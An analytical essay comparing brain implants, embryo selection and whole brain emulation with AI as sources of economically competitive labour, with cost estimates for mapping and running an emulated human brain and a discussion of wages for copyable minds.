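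Zheng and Meister (2025) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that better electrodes would not speed up human communication much. They estimate that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries roughly one bit. Their figures for speech, memory contests and video games are similar. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. But if people can only decide what to say at 10 bits per second, a telephone can already transmit their words as fast as they can choose them.

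If an analyst takes five hours to write a report and spends one of them typing, a perfect link between brain and computer would save at most that hour, because the other four are spent working out what to write. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes a similar argument from the book. It is hard to improve on eyes and hands for exchanging information with a computer, surgery is risky, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Copying knowledge directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

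In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious processing that controls movement. That is a good reason to doubt that 10 bits per second is a limit on the whole brain, but it matters more for jobs that depend on movement, such as operating a robot, than for jobs such as accounting.

Another reply is that an implant could add processing as well as bandwidth. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) provides some early evidence. The researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They recorded the firing patterns that went with successful recall and later used them to stimulate the same cells. Memory performance improved by about 35%. A future implant might hold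 more items at once than a brain can, or check a line of reasoning as the wearer thinks it.

An implanted chip that could reason would probably help its wearer, but an employer might not need the wearer, since the same chip could do its reasoning in a data center, without surgery or a salary. The wearer would have to contribute something the chip lacked, and the history of chess suggests that such contributions shrink as machines improve. An implant that made a brain learn faster or concentrate longer would avoid this objection, because the brain would still do the work, but nobody has demonstrated one that makes a healthy adult better at a job.

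### Two decades against a few months

A child from an embryo selected in December 2026 will be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. If the child went to university, they would start work around 2049, or later if they trained as a surgeon. If iterated selection became available in 2036, which would be early by Gwern's estimate, the first children born from it could not start work until the mid-2050s. Children from selected embryos also cannot benefit from later improvements in selection, because their genes are fixed at conception.

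AI developers replace their models within months, and Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as its predecessor. Children born from embryos selected today would be looking for their first jobs just before 2050, the median date experts gave for AI that outperforms professionals. AI will probably reach that level sooner. Brain emulations, if anyone can make them, would not need time to grow up.

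If governments stopped AI development or slowed it drastically, workers would compete mainly with one another, and small genetic gains could add up. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger ones over several generations. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, suggested that iterated selection might make people enough smarter to change the odds of building AI safely, but could not determine whether the odds would improve or worsen. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI, because more of the work on dangerous AI can be done in parallel.

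The slowdown would have to be long, because a five-year pause would end before the first children selected during it started school. A 40-year pause could give iterated selection time to work, and might then put unaltered people at a disadvantage even without AI. If selected people averaged 7 IQ points more, with the usual spread in both groups, a random unaltered person would still outscore a random selected one 37% of the time. With a 30-point gain, that would fall to 8%.

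## Transferring a human mind into a computer

Brain emulation would copy an adult brain that already has its skills, which would avoid the long wait for improved children to grow up. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for this in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. Researchers can now map the complete wiring of a fly's brain, but nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons.

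### Emulation and simulation

Following the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report having none. A diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

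The difference between an emulation of a worker and a model trained on the worker's records would matter to some employers. Suppose a firm trains a model on ten years of an accountant's emails and spreadsheets. The model might handle routine accounts much as the accountant does but make mistakes on a kind of merger that is new to both. An emulation of the accountant should approach the merger as the accountant would. The firm could also use a general AI model, which isn't a copy of any particular person but may be good at mergers.

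### From a preserved brain to a running model

The scan destroys the brain, so the donor has to die first. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Each pixel can cover no more than about 10 to 15 nanometers, because many of the structures that matter are 10 to 20 nanometers across.

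A newer method, expansion microscopy, makes the tissue bigger instead. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes how a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size. A light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometers, so after this expansion it can separate points that were originally about 10 nanometers apart. Fluorescent dyes can also show which proteins a cell contains, while electron microscopes reveal little about them.

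Software then follows each neuron from image to image and marks its synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The software sometimes mistakenly splits one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons, so people must check its work. Checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. The finished wiring map is called a connectome.

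The next step is to give each cell and synapse its behavior. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the simplest method, which Philip Shiu and colleagues used for a 2024 model of the fly brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, while its voltage steadily leaks back toward a resting level. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires. All the neurons have the same settings, and the strength of each connection comes straight from the map:

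strength from A to B = (+1 if A excites, −1 if A inhibits) × (number of synapses from A to B) × (one constant for the whole brain)

Suppose the constant is 0.2 and the threshold is 7. A neuron that receives signals through 50 exciting synapses and 10 inhibiting ones gets a total of 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8, so it fires. With 20 inhibiting synapses instead of 10, the total is 6, and the neuron does not fire.

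Synapses differ in strength and delay, and neurons differ in how they respond to the same input. A wiring map doesn't directly show these differences. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. In mice, researchers can record about a million of the 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

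Researchers building a human emulation would therefore probably have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. They would learn the rules for doing this from small animals, where they can record the living brain and map it afterwards. Schons calls the approach speculative. It is probably the part of the plan most likely to fail, because more money and better microscopes would not be enough if structure turned out to be a poor guide to behavior.

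It is also unclear how accurate the model would have to be. Artificial neural networks keep working after a lot of random damage, and brains may be similarly robust. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 10% at random. The errors mostly cancel, leaving the total off by about 0.3%. But if the model makes every input 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high. Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay, discussed LSD, which can transform a person's experience at a dose of 100 micrograms because it affects huge numbers of synapses in the same way. A model that left out one important chemical signal could behave normally in most tests but fail badly when that signal mattered.

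### What a human scan would cost

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of its synapses range from about 170 trillion to 500 trillion. Images of the whole brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. The table multiplies each price by 86 billion neurons.

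| Cost per neuron | Basis | Cost of a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents today | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent zebrafish work | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Price needed for a map costing about $1 billion | $860 million |

The biggest assumption is how much proofreading people will have to do. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Google Research has since released a tracing tool called PATHFINDER, which according to Schons cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would reduce the proofreading cost to roughly $90–260 million.

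Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, which would put a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Scaling up by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one, since laboratories could reuse the microscopes. The estimate uses today's equipment prices, so it may be too high. But if even one human neuron in a hundred still needed 40 hours of proofreading at $25 an hour, that work would cost $860 billion. Someone might pay $100 billion for a first scan, because the owner could make any number of copies from it.

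### Flies, mice and a disputed upload

The FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. When researchers activated the sugar-tasting neurons in Shiu's model, which uses this map, the signals spread to neurons that control feeding, and the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model could not fly, court a mate or learn.

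In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this model controlling a virtual fly. The fly walked around, cleaned itself and ate pieces of banana. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how a brain model controls a virtual fly's body. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching food, software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body and turns their activity into instructions, such as to walk forward or turn. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

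Eon was open about the weaknesses. Its engineers used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 command neurons and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. They called the activity in the visual system "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. Learning, hormones and states such as hunger are largely missing.

Critics objected that the brain model contributes little to the virtual fly's behavior. The virtual body has ready-made controllers for walking and grooming, so the brain model only has to select one. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements, but Eon's simulation does not include them. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

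An experiment in *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) supports the critics. The researchers connected a model of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the virtual fly walked very realistically. Realistic movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is accurate.

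A better test would be to replace the fly's connectome with random wiring and see whether the behavior gets worse. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggested this comparison in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In the same article, Shiu agreed that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". The field has no standard definition of success, and Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that it needs one.

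MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map, published in September, of 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with the neck connection between them intact. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, or about half an hour per neuron. Only 12% of the neurons in the male brain are wired differently from those in the female brain, yet males and females can respond very differently to the same stimulus. This suggests that an emulation could get most of a person's wiring right and still behave like someone else.

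Soon after the map came out, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained on one song, made little use of vision and could not play other songs. Mineault still thinks the nerve cord could greatly improve simulations, because researchers can now connect a brain model to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring.

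A complete connectome of a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of it. A program at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. The largest reconstructed piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. People had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their paper.

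Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, if someone invests about $100 million. On the optimistic schedule for larger brains, a convincing mouse emulation would arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human estimate is less than the $100 billion for a first human map, so it seems to depend on equipment getting cheaper. Schons adds that the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later.

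Schons doubts that AI would shorten this schedule by much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast work on tissue can go. This doubt may be too pessimistic about the computing steps, since AI has already removed much of the proofreading, which was the largest cost. It is more convincing about the laboratory work. Even on the optimistic schedule, human emulation would arrive at about the median date that experts gave for AI that outperforms professionals, and such AI seems likely to come first. Hanson's 1994 assumption that emulation would come before human-level AI now looks doubtful.

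### Why an emulated worker must be able to learn

Eon's fly has fixed synapses, so it does not learn from experience. In a living brain, synapses become stronger or weaker with use, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Under one well-known rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. Neuroscientists think changes like these store memories.

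A brain model with fixed synapses could hold a thought while activity continued to circulate, but it would form no lasting memory of it. People with severe damage to the hippocampus have a similar problem. They keep their old skills and many old memories, but they may forget a conversation within minutes. An emulated lawyer in this condition would know the law as of the day of the scan and might answer a short question well, but could not get to know a new client, follow a case for several weeks or learn to use new software.

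AI models do useful work even though their connections usually stay fixed during a task. This is possible because a model can take in hundreds of pages of notes at once and use them at every step. Human working memory holds only a few items, so an emulation with fixed synapses could keep notes too, but it would forget the first page before it had read much further. Its owner might be able to use it for jobs that take a few minutes, restoring the original copy after each one.

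Adding learning to an emulation is hard because a scan shows the brain at a single moment. It may reveal how strong a synapse is, but not the rule for how that strength changes. Researchers would have to work out the rules by studying living animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data of this kind for zebrafish larvae. Small mistakes in the rules could also build up. If an emulation strengthened its synapses by an extra 0.1% each day and nothing corrected the error, they would be 44% too strong after a year.

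Zanichelli and colleagues count full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, among the minimum requirements for an emulation. They also require complete and accurate wiring, diverse cell types and the chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. No existing model meets all of these. One convincing test would be to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain and see whether an emulation built from the scan remembers it.

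### Digital twins made from brain scans

Some projects model the human brain without mapping its neurons. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes one. In the project's first experiments, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner records where activity occurs in their brains, and magnetic sensors record how it changes over time. The researchers will use the data to build a model that predicts brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that they plan to collect data for five years and that it is unclear whether the model will be feasible or useful.

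The Stanford model would be a simulation. A cubic millimeter of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and these scanners cannot tell them apart, so the data leave out the detailed wiring that holds a person's skills and memories. The model might help doctors choose a treatment for a patient with a brain disorder, one of the project's goals, but it could not do the patient's job.

Making such a model bigger would not turn it into an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. Because they guessed the connections from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real neuron has, the model contained almost nothing of that researcher's mind.

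"Digital twin" is a loose term. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses it for a recreation of one brain that could learn and adapt like the original, which would be much closer to an emulation. Shiu suggested the term as a better name for Eon's fly.

### Working in a virtual office

An emulated brain would need some kind of body to sense or do anything. For office work, the body could be virtual and sit in a virtual room with a screen and a keyboard. Software would turn the image on the screen into signals in the optic nerve, and turn signals to the hands into keystrokes. It would also have to supply whatever else the brain normally gets from the body, including hormones. Eon's difficulties with a few simple fly behaviors suggest this would take a lot of work. An emulation that could learn might make the job easier by adapting to an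 imperfect body, as people adapt to artificial limbs.

With such a working body, an emulation could do most of what a remote employee does, such as writing software, preparing accounts or advising clients by video. AI is improving fastest at this kind of work, so emulations and AI would compete for many of the same jobs. An emulation would also need a robot body to do nursing or plumbing.

Hanson points out that an emulation's virtual workplace has to reflect the outside world, whereas a place for leisure can look like anything. To check a bridge, an emulated engineer would need measurements from it and a virtual model that bends as the steel would. A manager would need to hear about a late delivery when it happens. Cameras, sensors and written records can provide much of this information, but a person or a robot would have to collect the rest. Firms that already do most of their work on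 computers would be best able to employ emulations.

### Whether the copy is the same person

Some people would regard an emulation as the donor, still alive in a new form, because it has the donor's memories and character. Others think a person is a living body, so they would say the donor died and the emulation is someone else. Copying is a problem for the first view. If a company starts two emulations from one scan, they will soon have different experiences and become two individuals, who cannot both be the donor.

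Philosophers also disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Functionalists think a mind depends on how its parts interact, so a sufficiently accurate emulation would have experiences like the donor's. Others think consciousness requires a living brain, or some physical property that a computer lacks. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate a related question, whether brains compute at all. Even if brains do not compute, a computer might be able to calculate what a brain would do next, as it can calculate the path of a storm.

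The economic claim requires only that the copy work as well as the original, whether or not it is conscious or the same person. Those two questions would still affect who volunteers for a scan that destroys the brain and whether emulations should have the right to keep their wages.

A more practical problem is that the first human emulations may not be copies of anyone. Schons expects that no single brain will provide enough data, so researchers will combine data from many brains into a generic model without any one person's memories or personality. It would not have a surgeon's or a programmer's training. It might have to learn a trade, which could take years, although its owner could then copy the trained version.

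## What an emulated mind would cost to run, compared with AI and with people

An owner could copy a trained emulation any number of times, but each copy would need its own computers. On today's hardware, a detailed emulation would cost very roughly $8,000 to $40,000 per hour of work. Falling hardware prices might bring that down to an ordinary human wage by the middle of the century. They would do much less to narrow the cost gap between emulations and AI, because AI runs on the same chips and would get cheaper too.

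### How much calculation a brain needs

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include, so Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the computing it needs anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two cases near the bottom of that range. The simpler one uses basic neurons like those in the fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five parts, models the flow of ions through its membrane, and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. Neither case includes long-term learning.

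In the detailed case, synapses account for about 98% of the calculation. Updating a synapse takes about 8 operations, and the model updates each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second:

8 × 10,000 × 170 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second, so real-time emulation would take about 200,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that xAI's Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, might be enough, because in theory it can perform more than 10^20 operations per second. But that speed depends on circuits built to multiply large blocks of numbers, which suit AI models much better than the irregular connections of a brain.

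Most of the updates are unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. An "event-driven" model saves work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. If each synapse is updated once a second, at 100 operations per update, the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 operations per second. The detailed neurons change continuously, so they still need 3 × 10^17. The total therefore falls about 44-fold, to the capacity of roughly 5,000 chips. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several orders of magnitude even with detailed neurons, which looks too optimistic given how much calculation the neurons alone need.

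### Memory and speed

A computer has to store every synapse, even the idle ones. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes, and the extra variables needed for learning would roughly double that. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the emulation would take nearly 70,000 chips. Storing some numbers less precisely might cut the memory by a third, and leaving out the weakest half of the synapses would halve what remained, bringing the total to about 23,000 chips. A plausible range is 10,000 to 40,000, depending on how many synapses the model can do without.

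These estimates are rough, and the calculations below use 20,000 chips. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still behave properly with half its synapses missing. If the brain has 500 trillion synapses, the highest common estimate, the number of chips nearly triples.

Memory also limits existing simulations. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run of the Fudan University model on 14,012 chips, where memory determined how many neurons each chip could hold. Even with only 47.8 trillion synapses, the model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so simulating an hour would have taken almost three days.

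Better chips and software could make an emulation faster than a person, but probably not by much. The detailed model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must exchange signals before the next step. With 20,000 chips, each handles about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds at the chip's full speed. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for everything else. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update the neurons.

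In 1994, Hanson imagined much faster minds, such as an upload with a body 7 millimeters tall that thought and moved about 260 times faster than a person. He assumed computers made of molecular-scale mechanical parts, and a brain model that needed only 10^15 bits of memory, about a thirteenth of what 20,000 H100s hold.

### The price of an hour's work

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year H100 rental prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation running on them at human speed would cost $40,000 per hour of work, and one running five times faster would cost $8,000. A professional who charges $200 an hour is 40 to 200 times cheaper.

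Buying the hardware might cost less than renting it. The American supercomputer El Capitan has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for the learning version of the emulation with every synapse included. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of such a machine at $600 million. Spread over five years, that is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. For an emulation running at human speed, this is still 70 times the professional's fee. If an emulated brain had to sleep for a third of the time, and its owner could not avoid this by restarting a rested copy, each working hour would cost 50% more.

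AI can do far more work than emulations could on the same chips. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running its models. On tasks that GPT-5 could do, those chips could match the output of about 7 million people, though the estimate is speculative and ranges from 400,000 to 300 million. The same chips could run 24 emulations, which would do the work of 24 to 120 people. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 could spend $1 to $10 on a programming task that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100.

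An emulation would have the abilities of the person it was copied from, so it could do things that AI still cannot. But that person could do them too. At current prices, an employer would use AI for the tasks AI can do and hire a living person for the rest, which leaves very little work for an emulation.

### What would make emulations cheaper

The cost of running an emulation at human speed would have to fall by a factor of 2,000, or halve about 11 times, to reach $20 an hour. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. At that rate, 11 halvings would take about 19 years, or between 15 and 25 given the uncertainty in the trend. The central estimate is therefore around 2045, slightly before Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation, the late 2040s. So the high cost of running an emulation today is weak evidence that living people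 would be cheaper by the time emulations existed.

The trend may be too favorable, because it measures peak calculation while an emulation mainly needs memory. From Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan in 2024, the processing power of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold, but their memory grew only 540-fold. If the two machines cost about the same, memory per dollar doubled every 2.2 years, and 11 halvings in the cost of memory would take 24 years. Memory has recently become more expensive. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) reports a forecast that contract prices for computer memory, including the kind in AI chips, would rise 80–85% in the first quarter of 2026. The current shortage will probably end well before 2045, but it shows that hardware prices don't fall on a fixed schedule.

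Engineers could also change the model or the machine. The table shows how several changes would affect the cost of running an emulation at human speed, with H100s at $2 an hour.

| Version | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model that can learn | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Same model if memory were free | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Very simple neurons and synapses | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Distilled model needing 10^15 operations per second | 3–20 | $6–40 |

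Simulating simpler neurons saves much more calculation than memory, because the number of synapses stays the same. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the Fudan cluster's total chip memory as 224 terabytes, which is at most 4.7 bytes for each synapse in the model. Even at that rate, 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 10,000 H100s.

Purpose-built chips could put more memory next to each processor. "Neuromorphic" chips go further and, like the brain, work only when signals arrive. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain's neuron count would take about 75 of these systems, and matching its synapse count would take more than 1,300. Neuromorphic chips are also poorly suited to simulating detailed neurons, which change continuously. Specialized hardware might well make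 emulations ten times cheaper, but it seems unlikely to provide the whole 2,000-fold reduction.

### Distilling an emulation

Distillation could save much more. In AI, it means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Someone could run an emulation for a while, record what it did, and train an ordinary neural network to respond the same way.

Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. A neural network can use the H100's fast multiplying circuits, which have a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI assumes that AI models run at 5–30% of that peak, so a network that needs 10^15 operations per second would require 3 to 20 chips and cost $6 to $40 an hour. At that cost, a distilled emulation could compete with people on today's hardware.

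But Carlsmith was estimating what it takes to match human abilities with the right software. Copying a particular person could take more. Recordings of activity inside the emulated brain would provide much richer training data than its words and actions alone. Predicting what the emulation would do in the next few seconds might be fairly easy, but predicting how it would change after six months in a new job is harder, and the training data might have to include many such periods. Generating a year of experience would cost between $70 million and $350 million. A company could recover that by selling many copies, but if emulations are conscious, it would be putting someone through that year to produce training data.

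Even a successful distilled emulation would have to compete with AI built for the job. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. People think at about eight tokens a second. At that pace, GPT-5 needs at most 5 × 10^12 operations per second, a two-hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. On a programming task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 may use about 30 times as many tokens as the person, but it would still do only about a sixth as much calculation as the brain.

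AI is also getting cheaper much faster than chips are improving. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, while chips improved by about half each year, so most of the fall must come from better models and software. Developers can redesign an AI model however they like if it does the job, but they can make an emulation more efficient only in ways that preserve the person's abilities, including those the brain performs inefficiently.

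### Whether AI or emulation comes first

In 1994 Hanson argued that emulation might come before human-level AI because engineers could copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, if they knew how each small part responds to its inputs. He compared this to "porting" software, or moving it to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as they understand the language it is written in. He thought that writing an intelligent program from scratch might be much harder.

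He still favored this order decades later. Around the time of *The Age of Em*, he told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that emulation needed cheap computers, detailed scans and models of every type of brain cell, and that all three would probably be good enough "within roughly a century". He said the scenario was worth a book if it had even a 1% chance of happening. Later he bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that emulations would arrive before AGI designed from scratch. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where 71 forecasters gave Hanson about a 3% chance as of late 2024.

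The weakness in the porting argument is that AI developers also found a way to avoid understanding intelligence. They train a large network on human writing and other data instead of writing its abilities by hand, and it develops abilities they cannot fully explain. Copying a brain, however, has turned out to require understanding a lot about how cells and synapses behave.

More money for brain research might not reverse the order. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers must make partial emulations before a complete one, and that the partial ones would give AI developers new capabilities. For instance, a working model of how the cortex learns from a few examples might improve AI long before anyone could copy a whole person. The argument is plausible but speculative.

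AI could speed up emulation research, but not every laboratory step. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test their methods on mice before destroying a human brain. AI would keep improving in the meantime. Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, notes that AI already does much of the work that fiction gave to uploads, such as writing reports and software, and concludes that simulated brains are unlikely ever to be in economic demand. That is probably right for general office work, unless AI progress stalls well short of human ability for several decades.

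### Work that might still go to an emulation

An employer might want an emulation of a particular person. Suppose a government trusts one official to oversee its most powerful AI systems but needs a thousand people to do the job. It could train AI to imitate the official's judgments, but the AI might behave differently from the official in situations its training didn't cover. An accurate emulation would have the official's values as well as their habits. At $40,000 an hour, a few copies might be worth having for decisions that affect millions of people.

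The government would need good evidence that the copy was accurate, because small errors in its chemistry could change its judgment without making it incoherent. Even a perfect copy might change after learning that it was one of a thousand and lived in a computer. Developers can test an AI model millions of times and retrain it. They could also test an emulation extensively, but retraining it would defeat the purpose of copying someone trusted. A thousand carefully chosen living officials, at $200 an hour each, would cost as much as five emulations running at human speed.

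Emulations would have better prospects if governments halted the development of more capable AI for decades. Existing models would still do the work they can do now, but emulations could take over jobs that need human-level ability as hardware became cheaper. If governments enforced the halt by limiting the production of advanced chips, they would also hold back emulations, each of which might need thousands of chips. If they restricted only the training of new AI models, chip prices could keep falling, and emulations might eventually cost less than the people they were copied from.

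## How copying trained minds would push wages toward the cost of running them

If an emulation ever costs less to run than a person costs to hire, lenders and employers can profit by copying it, and the copies will compete for work. Hanson argued in 1994 that this competition would push pay down to little more than the cost of the hardware. He was writing about emulations, but much of the argument also applies to AI, which companies can already copy.

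### What software can do that a brain cannot

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys ways a mind running on a computer could outdo a person. Of these, copying matters most for wages. Raising an American child cost $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, whereas a copy of a trained software worker needs only hardware. The table lists the main abilities and the extent to which today's AI has them.

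| Ability | What an emulation could do with it | Does AI have it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Start work at once with the original's training | Yes |
| Changing speed | Think faster on more hardware, or slower at less cost | Yes, within the limits of the chips |
| Pausing and backing up | Stop between jobs, or return to an earlier state | Yes |
| Moving over a network | Take a job in another city without traveling | Yes |
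| Editing | Remove boredom or correct a weakness | Partly, since developers can retrain a model but cannot predict every effect |
| Sharing skills | Pass one skill to another mind without lessons | Partly, since one model can train on another's outputs |
| Copying a team | Duplicate a group that already works well together | Yes, for groups of AI agents |

Small differences in speed add up. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than an extra month of working time each year. But more hardware speeds up only the parts of a task that can run side by side. If a fraction f of the task can be split among n processors, Amdahl's law gives the speedup:

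speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

When 95% of a task can be split among processors, 1,000 of them finish it only about 20 times faster than one would. Copies of a worker face the same limit. A thousand copies of a lawyer could draft a thousand contracts in the time it takes to draft one, but they would speed up work on a single contract by less than a factor of a thousand.

Backups would help with tiredness. Sotala describes a proposal to save an upload while it is rested and motivated, run it until it begins to tire, then delete it and restart from the saved version. AI models don't get bored, so their owners don't need to do this.

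AI is weakest at learning on the job. A copy of an emulated accountant who had worked at a firm for ten years would already know its clients, but what one copy of an AI model learns from a client usually reaches the other copies only through written notes or retraining.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson explained the economics using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't feel strongly about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay to copy her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start with nothing. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires some minimum income.

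If contract lawyers earn enough, a copy with no savings can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. Another copy is worth making as long as the going wage exceeds the minimum a copy needs, including the loan payments.

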